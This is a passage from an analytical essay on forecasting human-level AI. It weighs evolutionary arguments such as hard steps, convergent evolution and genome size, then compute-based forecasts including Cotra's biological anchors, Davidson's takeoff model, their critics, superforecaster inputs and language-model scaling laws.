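However, the Self-Indication Assumption does not favour the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence arose quickly and reliably, few civilisations would appear as late as ours, 4.5 billion years after their planet formed. Older civilisations might also have colonised Earth before we evolved. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than one case per solar system. If it took a thousand planets to produce intelligence once, simulating the process would take a thousand times as much compute.

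Many people will find this result too strong for an argument that uses almost no biology. The Self-Indication Assumption also implies that anyone who sees even the slightest chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does. Shulman and Bostrom do not choose between the two assumptions. Those who reject the Self-Indication Assumption need evidence that is not distorted by the selection effect.

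### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Intelligent observers will always find that each step necessary for intelligence occurred at least once among their own ancestors. They won't necessarily find convergent evolution, in which other branches of life took similar steps independently, so finding it suggests that those steps were not extremely unlikely.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, and they have memory, communicate visually and use tools. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and pulled a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago,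 also use tools and have some sense of number.

In slides on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, Shulman lists three possible readings of these cases. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a wormlike ancestor. Or evolution may easily reach the level of octopuses, crows and elephants, but need a very unlikely step to get from there to humans. Or the common ancestor may have happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend.

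The second reading is hard to test. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, which would be surprising if the last step were easy. But the first species to reach it might prevent others from doing so. Humans may have done this, since they occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and all other hominids are extinct.

Eyes show how the third reading could be true. Many branches of animals evolved eyes separately, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, inherited from a common ancestor. Brains could depend on a similar inheritance that nobody has noticed. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so their origin could have been arbitrarily unlikely. That would matter less to engineers if artificial neurons already reproduce whatever is essential about real ones.

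A crow's intelligence may also be a kind that cannot develop into a human's, just as a chess program cannot be extended into a general reasoner. These cases are still evidence that memory, flexible learning and tool use do not require extraordinary luck once nerves exist.

### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of evolution on Earth to argue that intelligent life is rare. Intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve here, and Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years in all. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs should be close to the time a planet allows, so the time needed is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, civilisations would usually appear early, and ours did not. It is therefore probably much longer, which means most planets stop being habitable before intelligence evolves.

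Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, calls an essential step "hard" if it is unlikely to happen in the time available. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote, in which a person has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average, the easiest lock takes 36 seconds and the hardest takes 100 hours. Almost everyone fails, but we hear only about the successes. In those, the hard locks all take similar times, well under an hour each, whether they would normally take ten hours or a million years. The time left at the end is also about as long as the time spent on each hard lock. If ten minutes remain, there were probably about six hard locks, and certainly not hundreds.

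A planet's chance of completing n hard steps within a short time t is proportional to tⁿ. If Earth has used four fifths of its habitable time, the proportion of successful planets that finish as early as Earth did is 0.8ⁿ. This is 80 per cent for one hard step and 21 per cent for seven, the figure Hanson calculated. For a hundred hard steps it is about two in ten billion. Carter originally put the limit on hard steps at about three, using an older and longer estimate of Earth's habitable time.

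From this, Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were a few hard, or highly improbable, steps and that ordinary evolution produced most of the development between them. They also infer with high confidence that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. This offers engineers only limited reassurance, because the model restricts the number of hard steps, but a single one could still have odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

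A team of earth scientists and astronomers has since questioned whether there were any hard steps at all. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for humans and for some of the earlier forms of life that humans needed, and that new conditions for life arose one after another as the planet changed. For example, animals could not breathe oxygen until microbes had been releasing it for a very long time. If so, humans arrived late because the planet changed slowly, and Carter could no longer treat the pace of evolution and the lifetime of the planet as unrelated.

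If Mills and colleagues are right, step 2 of the evolutionary argument becomes much more plausible, at least for planets like Earth. A computer would not have to wait for oxygen, so the time evolution took would make the search look harder than it was. But they have only offered an alternative explanation and haven't proved that each step was likely. Astronomers may eventually be able to test it. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, if no hard steps exist, the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets should include every type that Earth has had, from its early history to the present.

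### The size of the genome

The human genome also gives an estimate of how much information evolution had to find. It has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds and so carrying two bits. The total is about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, roughly what fits on the CD-ROM in Tyler's talk. This is a generous upper limit on the inherited information that goes into a brain, because the same genome also builds the rest of the body.

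The brain has at least a hundred trillion connections between neurons, so the genome cannot list each one. It must instead contain something like rules for growing a brain that can learn. This is reasonable encouragement for people who expect human-level AI soon, because it suggests that a general learner does not need an enormous design. Large networks already have many more parameters than the genome has letters.

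But a small design may still be hard to find. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Even if each had tried a different genome, 10⁴⁰ trials would cover every possible sequence of only about 66 DNA letters, or 133 bits. Baum concluded that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force. It reached a genome of billions of letters by building on partial successes, and the size of the genome does not indicate how common such partial successes are.

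Another objection is that the genome does not specify a brain by itself. A brain also requires an egg cell to read the genome, chemistry to fold the proteins, a mother's body, and years of experience and teaching. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, as with the programs in Levin's search. Six billion bits are enough when a living cell reads them, but a computer would first need software that does what the cell does.

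One possible reply is that the laws of physics are short, so a programmer could add them to the genome without making the description much longer. The objection then becomes one about compute, because simulating every molecule in a growing child would take vastly more computation than simulating the child's neurons. A programmer could replace the cell with something simpler that needs less computation, but the six-billion-bit limit would no longer apply, since nobody knows how long a design for a brain would be if it were written for that replacement.

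Baum also argued that the genome's organisation helps evolution to search, because it represents bodies in a form that small changes can usefully modify. Some of this organisation evolved before the first neurons. Estimates that start with neurons omit that earlier evolution, so whoever writes the simulation has to supply a good representation or use additional compute to find one.

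## Forecasts calculated from computing power

Forecasters have used several biological quantities to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need. The largest is the total computation performed over the course of evolution. To get a date, they extend the trend in how much compute people can afford until it reaches the estimated amount.

### Matching the speed of the brain

Early forecasts assumed that human-level AI would require a computer as fast as the brain. Moravec began with the retina because computer programs could already do similar work, such as detecting edges and motion. In a 1998 paper he estimated that matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and he expected cheap computers to be that fast in the 2020s. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005),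 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020. He predicted human-level AI in 2029, which left scientists some years to copy the brain's methods in software.

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reviewed ways of estimating how much computing power would match the brain's. One method counts the signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or connections, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second, so the total is roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce, the estimate is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.

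The fastest supercomputer of 2012 matched Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed and exceeded Moravec's about a hundredfold, but no one has since written the software for human-level AI. The brain's speed helps estimate how fast a computer must be to run an intelligent program, but not how hard it is to find that program.

### The cost of training

Open Philanthropy asked Cotra for a report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) replaced the brain's speed with the compute needed for training, the process developers now use to make their most capable programs. She defines TAI, or transformative AI, as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. She asks how much compute a developer would need to train it with 2020 methods and a few years of effort. A biological anchor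 is an estimate of that amount based on a biological quantity.

For four of her six anchors, Cotra multiplies three numbers:

training compute = F × H × N

F is the computation the model does per second of experience. H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed before the model's performance can be scored. N is the number of H-second stretches that training takes. Cotra estimates from trends in existing networks that N is about 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many stretches.

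One of her examples is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per second, which puts the model between a bee and a mouse. N is then about 65 billion. She sets H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds, since people need hours to learn a game well. Multiplying N, H and the FLOP per second gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020.

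For transformative AI, Cotra centres F on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her estimate for the brain, to allow for designs less efficient than nature's. P is about 3 × 10¹⁴, close to the number of synapses. H is her biggest source of uncertainty. A language model that predicts the next word gets a score within about a second. But Cotra suspects that transformative AI would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and the usual training methods are far less efficient. GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, and was still much less useful than a person in most jobs that involve language. Evolution selected animals for efficient learning over generations that lasted months or years, so H might have to be that long. Lengthening H from half a minute to a year multiplies the compute by a million.

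Developers may be able to avoid such long horizons. People can reward early steps that they expect to help later, as parents praise a child for doing homework. Developers could also train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain many of them together. Cotra thought a horizon of hours or days was most likely, but could not rule out anything from one second to several years.

### Six anchors and their weights

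| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A thousand times the calculation a brain does by age 32 | 10²⁷, later raised to 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network of roughly brain size, H around 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, H of about 5 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A network of roughly brain size, H around 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
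| Long horizon | A network of roughly brain size, H around a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the calculation done by animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times what DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra raised this estimate a thousandfold, partly because neural networks need far more experience than people. She also reasoned that if so little compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it and profited from it. She therefore ruled out totals below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to those up to 10²⁷, which raised the anchor's median to 10²⁸.

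Under the genome anchor, developers would need a network of about 750 million parameters that does as much calculation as a brain. Cotra doubted that anyone could design one soon without learning how the genome builds a brain, or finding something equally compact. The anchor also implies that a model that learns games quickly would have cost only two or three million dollars in 2020, but nobody had made one. The anchor is still informative about premise 2. Like the long-horizon anchor, it assumes horizons of years, but its median is more than four orders of magnitude lower. That difference is a rough estimate of how much compute developers could save by knowing what evolution built into the genome.

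The weights are Cotra's own judgements, and together they give a 90 per cent chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation or less would be enough. One reason she gives is that networks had learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution used. She also argues that a training run of 10⁴¹ FLOP would be so far beyond anything people have tried that even experts couldn't be confident it would fail. But that is an equally good reason to doubt that it would succeed, and if evolution on Earth was lucky, the amount needed could be greater than evolution's total.

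Her 90 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that developers have all the data and training environments they need. The model therefore assumes premise 4, treats premise 2 as very likely, and calculates what follows if both are true.

### From a requirement to a year

According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra separately estimates how much compute transformative AI needs and how much a developer can afford. With the weights in the table, her combined estimate of the requirement centres on roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. She calculates what a developer can afford in a given year by multiplying the money available for the largest training run by the FLOP that a dollar buys and by the gain from better algorithms since 2020. At the price she assumed in 2022, a billion dollars would buy 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025. If better algorithms had cut the requirement to a quarter by then, this would count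 as about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute.

The probability for a given year is the share of the combined estimate at or below the amount affordable that year. For 2050 it was about 46 per cent.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute list the trends Cotra expected after 2025. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years and spending on the largest training run to double every 2.5 years. Spending starts at a billion dollars in 2025, rises quickly at first, and slows once it reaches 1 per cent of GDP. Cotra also expected better algorithms to halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years. Together, the three trends multiply effective compute by 2.1 to 2.5 each year.

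In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalls that in 2020 she gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI, then thirty years away, and a probability of roughly 15 per cent by 2036. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra writes that the model's probabilities are probably too high for the first few years, when a lack of data or testing could hold back a developer who has enough compute. She thinks they are probably too low for the 2070s, because by then someone may well have found a different route to transformative AI.

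In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040. She had found that newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one in her original estimate, that large companies paid a half to a third of the rental prices she had used, and that developers kept their chips busier. Together these make compute roughly ten times cheaper, but at her growth rates that brings the forecast only about three years closer, so most of the shift must have come from other changes. She also now thought that training on short horizons might be enough and that less capable AI could be transformative.

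### Faster growth than the models assumed

In 2023 Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which AI contributes to its own progress, which Cotra's model leaves out. In Davidson's model, increasing the effective compute that goes into an AI system increases the number of economic tasks it can do. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on this approach, explains that AI that automates more tasks attracts more investment and speeds up progress in chips and algorithms, all of which lead to better AI. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the inputs and see the results.

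Davidson expected about three years to pass between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a further year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. The feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 in Cotra's model to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten.

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions of both models with data from Epoch AI. He found that effective compute was growing about 10.7-fold a year, because each year developers used 3.6 times as much physical compute and algorithms became 3 times as efficient. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that algorithms would improve only about 1.3-fold a year. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concluded in a February 2026 retrospective that this low estimate was the main reason their dates now look too late.

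Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on a single paper about image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the paper found, the compute needed to match one early network fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly towards a benchmark but nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

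A small change in the assumed growth rate of effective compute changes the forecast date a lot. Going from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to 10³⁵ FLOP is an increase of twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 12 / log₁₀ g years if effective compute grows g-fold each year.

| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 to 2.5 | Cotra's trends after 2025 | 31 to 37 | 2051 to 2057 |
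| 3.6 | What Cotra and Davidson expected, according to Astral Codex Ten | 22 | 2042 |
| 5.2 | Cotra's trends, but with algorithms improving 3-fold | 17 | 2037 |
| 10.7 | Crox's comparison with Epoch AI's data | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the rate for algorithms alone brings the date forward by 14 to 20 years, which supports Alexander's diagnosis. But he uses the figure 3.6 both for the measured growth in physical compute and for the growth in total effective compute that Cotra and Davidson supposedly expected. The second use is doubtful, because steady 3.6-fold growth gives a date of 2042, too early for a model with a median around 2050, and Crox puts the original rate in Davidson's model at about 2.5. If 2.5 is correct, algorithms still account for the largest part of the error, but more than two fifths of it comes from physical compute, which Alexander thinks the two models predicted fairly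 well.

Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's numbers. Crox got that date by first assuming faster growth, which moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. He then lowered the compute required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, though he considered anything from 1 to 10 per cent plausible. About half of the move to 2030 therefore depends on this rough judgement.

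Nobody can yet tell whether Cotra's date is wrong, because her growth rates were too low but her requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP remains mostly untested. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold every year since 2020, the largest training runs of 2026 amount to about 10²⁹ FLOP. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, and AI has not made the economy grow ten times as fast, so this anchor was probably too low. The medians of the other five anchors are between two and twelve orders of magnitude higher than 2026's largest runs. Effective compute would reach 10³⁵ FLOP by 2032 if it kept growing at the recent rate, which depends on the supply of chips, power and money.

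Astral Codex Ten treats the short-horizon anchor as refuted too, because METR's tests show that AI systems can already do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds. This confuses METR's horizon, which describes what a finished system can do, with H in Cotra's formula, which describes how the system is trained. Today's models learned largely by predicting the next word, with some training on longer tasks. If they can now do hours of work, short-horizon training may carry over to long tasks better than Cotra feared, which would favour the short-horizon anchor.

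### Objections to the method

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's approach in 2021, in a dialogue with imaginary opponents. He argued that the anchors have no connection with how anyone will build AGI, because the compute it needs depends on the method, and people will probably discover new methods. He thought the brain's computing speed and the total computation done by evolution were no better as guides than the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts, which nobody would use to predict when AGI will arrive. He expected AGI before 2050 because, with so many researchers looking for better methods, someone was likely to find one before existing methods had time to succeed.

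He also predicted that the estimates would keep moving, writing that two years before the end of the world "there'll be another published biologically inspired estimate showing ...". *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page on the dispute, quotes this line and the claim it answers, that Cotra's method would also have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years. If that claim is right, the method itself did not keep pushing the date back, though 2050 could still be wrong.

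Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, objected in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky mostly criticises assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how developers will build transformative AI. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends a more modest use of the method, to set rough limits on the date. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, he calls it the best available way to make a best guess, but admits that it lacks the long history of climate modelling. Even rough limits depend on the estimates of how much compute is required. Those estimates could be too high if a developer finds a method that needs far less compute than the lowest anchor, or too low if developers lack a necessary idea and fail even with more than the highest.

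Events since 2021 have given each side some support. Astral Codex Ten points out that AI has improved mainly through larger training runs and measurable gains in efficiency, as Cotra's model assumes, and that no completely new approach has replaced them. But it credits Yudkowsky with expecting AGI sooner than Cotra did. A reply on the forum LessWrong disputes the first point. From about 2024, developers made large gains by letting models think longer about each question, and GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. This looks like the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, and a model based only on training compute does not include it. A reader answered that longer thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace many further orders of magnitude of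 training.

The LessWrong reply also criticises the weighted average. Averaging does not help if the anchors have nothing to do with the answer, and the reply treats an anchor based mostly on the nervous activity of worms as a sign that the procedure went wrong. Errors do partly cancel when each guess is roughly right, so the product of five guesses that are each off by about a factor of two is typically off by less than a factor of five. Alexander defends the average on the grounds that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so using only the medium-horizon anchor would hardly change the result. That is a good reason not to worry about the worms, but it also means that the forecast depends on the medium-horizon anchor, which nobody has shown to be right either.

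A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist argues that Cotra's elaborate model is little more than a restatement of Moore's law, because if compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, it will eventually meet any requirement, even the compute needed to simulate evolution. The forecast does depend heavily on falling prices. Without them, Cotra's other two trends would take 44 to 58 years to cover twelve orders of magnitude, instead of 31 to 37 with them. Scott Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model is useful because it calculates when the trend reaches the requirement. He adds that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, but this relies on a forecast that nobody can check yet. He credits Nostalgebraist with noticing how little evidence supported Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress.

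Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, objected in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it uses a single fixed value for important trends, such as the rate at which prices fall. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes, however, that Cotra considered her trends in price, spending and algorithms much more tentative than her anchors, and that her estimate of the computing requirement was itself very uncertain, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

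If growth is certain to be 2.3-fold a year but the requirement could be anywhere from 10³² to 10³⁸ FLOP, the date falls between 2045 and 2061, counting from 2020. If the requirement is certain to be 10³⁵ FLOP but growth could be anywhere from 2-fold to 10.7-fold a year, the date falls between 2032 and 2060, a much wider range. Leaving out uncertainty about growth therefore made early dates look too unlikely. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn estimated that 2025 to 2040 was the most likely period.

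Sarma and colleagues report that models based on compute now give central estimates in the 2030s. They recommend that researchers independent of the AI companies test the main assumptions and compare the predictions with what happens, as climate modellers and economic forecasters do.

### The model with other people's inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on global risks made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Some of them predicted the price of compute, the cost of the largest training run and progress in algorithms. Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and kept her estimate of the compute required.

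The superforecasters expected much slower growth in hardware and spending than Cotra did. They forecast that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years and that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years. These inputs move the model's median to about 2090, and the spending forecast makes the biggest difference. Many forecasters had taken the current cost of a training run and added a modest increase, and their median for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar reports that Epoch AI's estimates for 2023 were already higher. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with the compute requirement halving every 1.6 years, although their question covered only image recognition. That is a 1.5-fold gain each year, half the rate that Crox later found in Epoch AI's data.

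The forecasters also gave direct probabilities for AGI. They estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists, so they were forecasting one philosopher's opinion.

| Source of the probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, asked directly about AGI | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| Experts, asked directly about AGI | 3% | 46% | 85% |
| Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs | 3% | 20% | 61% |
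| Cotra's model with her own inputs | 8% | 46% | 78% |

The superforecasters' direct estimate for 2050 is almost the same as the one their compute forecasts imply, and the experts' estimate matches Cotra's own. These similarities don't show that either group reasoned as her model does, because the model gives the chance that a developer can afford enough compute for transformative AI, while the direct question is about AGI. The groups were also small, with about 30 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts, of whom only five specialised in AI.

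A survey after the tournament suggests that the match is a coincidence. In it, 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 13 per cent for AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or transform the world as profoundly. The probability is lower than the tournament's 21 per cent for 2050, even though 2070 is twenty years later. The stricter definition may explain some of the drop. The superforecasters who took part in both had also given 21 per cent in the tournament, so a change in who answered cannot explain why the tournament figure was higher.

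The survey also covered transformative AI, defined as growth in world output of more than 15 per cent in a single year. The superforecasters gave this about a 3.8 per cent chance by 2070, and the experts gave it 16 per cent. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35 per cent chance that enough compute will be affordable by then, even though her definition of transformative AI requires faster growth, around 30 per cent a year.

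According to Hadshar's summary of the tournament, some teams thought larger models might be enough, citing the rapid progress of language models. Others expected AGI to need a fundamental breakthrough or a better understanding of human thought, and one team wrote that the current path "does not necessarily lead to AGI by just adding more computational power". Superforecasters who accepted the model's 35 per cent and still gave transformative AI 3.8 per cent would have to give affordable compute only about a one-in-nine chance of leading to it by 2070. Most of them probably also rejected Cotra's estimate of the compute required.

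## What larger training runs have bought, and how long they can grow

People who call modern AI "brute force" usually mean that developers give one general learning method more compute every year. They rarely mean enumeration or a rerun of evolution. Cotra's forecast assumes that giving a general method more compute will keep working, and so far no other kind of search has produced systems with such a wide range of abilities.

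### Gradient descent as a search

A language model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.69 if p is one half and 1.95 if p is one seventh. The model's loss is its average error over many tokens. Developers train the model by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections that reduce the loss. After each batch of text, they work backwards through the network to find the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. They then move every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

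Training works backwards through a network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token to run the network forwards, and twice that to work backwards. A training run with N parameters and D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. In a network of 70 billion parameters, changing one parameter at a time to see whether the loss fell would take 70 billion forward passes for a single correction, while working backwards gives the same information with the computation of two.

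In most of their experiments, Kaplan and colleagues adjusted each network's parameters 250,000 times. Each adjustment produced a different network, so gradient descent found a good one after trying 250,000. Their largest networks had 1.5 billion parameters, and even if each parameter could take only two values, the number of possible networks of that size would have about 450 million digits.

This works only if a small change to the parameters makes a small change to the loss, so people have to design a network with that property. The programs in Levin's search don't have it, because changing one bit usually breaks them.

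### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), made the best-known case for relying on compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use ever more computation eventually beat methods with researchers' own knowledge built in. Building in knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off, while computation keeps getting cheaper.

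The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive, deep search of possible moves. Researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess were dismayed and dismissed it as brute force. Go programs followed the same course about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features that people had chosen.

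Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. None of his examples worked by trying every possibility, since even the chess program could not go through every possible game. The winning methods also still used some human knowledge, and he notes that vision networks have convolution and certain other assumptions built in. Somebody had to invent each method before more compute could improve it, but the invention itself could take little compute. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay that is very optimistic about scaling, mentions that researchers trained the original Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on eight chips in a few days.

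The essay therefore supports a comparison between methods, but it doesn't establish that any existing method will reach human-level AI with enough compute. Sutton doesn't believe this. In an interview reported in IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he said that more compute is useful but is not the core of intelligence, and that AI still needs breakthroughs. He nevertheless gave human-level AI a 25 per cent chance within five years and a 50 per cent chance within fifteen, which is about 2040. His date is close to the one in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, but his forecast depends on new ideas.

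Sutton also thinks the program will be short. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he said the core of a generally intelligent agent might take something like five pages of code, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). That would support premise 1. But five pages hold perhaps 15,000 characters, and even at one bit per character, that is far more than the roughly 130 bits that enumeration could cover in thirty years. People would still have to find the program by understanding the problem or by a guided search.

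### How much compute lowers the error

A history of winning methods does not tell a forecaster how much a given increase in compute will buy. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured this for language models. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages. When developers split the compute well between a larger network and more training, the loss L falls with compute C along a smooth curve:

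L is proportional to 1 / C^0.050

Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4 per cent, so halving the loss takes about a million times (2²⁰) the compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls such small gains diminishing returns. The trend was very regular over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The exact shape of the network hardly mattered, so improving the Transformer after its invention took little further insight into its shape. For example, a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

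The formula cannot hold forever, because its loss approaches zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve must flatten at some point. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula:

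L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the error that no training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The N term is the error from having a finite network, and the D term is the error from training on a finite amount of text. Halving the N term takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the D term takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to N × D, so halving the removable error takes 7.7 × 11.9, or roughly 90, times the compute.

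The two teams also disagreed about how to use more compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a network 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the size of the corrections, which should shrink as a run nears its end. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every model and taken results for smaller amounts of text from partway through long runs, before the corrections had shrunk. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this made training on less text look less effective than it is, and contributed to the advice to enlarge the network faster than the text.

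Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters that was trained on about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. Developers following the earlier formula had been wasting compute on networks that were too large.

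Chinchilla's formula needed correcting too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fit did not match the data, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. It also implied that training should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained with 20. The corrected fit gives about 20, with exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for tokens.

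| Fit | Floor | Extra compute to halve the removable error | Years at fourfold annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | None | 1,000,000 times | 10 |
| DeepMind, 2022 | 1.69 | 90 times | 3.3 |
| Epoch AI's correction, 2024 | 1.82 | 49 times | 2.8 |

The first row looks much worse than the others mainly because its formula has no floor, so all the error is treated as removable. Under the corrected fit, Chinchilla has a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is removable. Using 49 times the compute would reduce the loss to 1.90, a fall of 4 per cent, and no amount of compute could reduce it below 1.82.

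These formulas are least reliable for training runs much larger than those used to fit them, which are the runs a thirty-year forecast most needs to predict. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their trend was slightly curved, so small models were a misleading guide to large ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the runs used to fit it well, but that its predictions get worse as compute increases beyond the range of those runs.

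### From lower error to new abilities

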